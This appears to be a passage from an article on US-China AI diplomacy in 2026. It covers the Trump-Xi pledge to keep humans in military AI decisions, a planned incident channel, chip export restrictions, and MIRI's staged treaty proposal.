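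Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would also exchange methods for testing models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

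At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It may last because, as with the early Antarctic restrictions, the parties have little to gain from what it rules out, in this case letting a machine start a war. But an outsider could hardly check whether a human had made a particular decision, and the pledge doesn't limit how capable AI becomes.

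The latest American restrictions on chips for China came three days before the summit. AsiaOne also reports that China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own. The chips that the United States allows may therefore give it little bargaining power.

MIRI's staged plan for a treaty begins with a joint declaration by the US and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communications and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries have an oral pledge and an agreement to set up a channel, but they haven't announced any arrangement to notify each other of training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts to settle.
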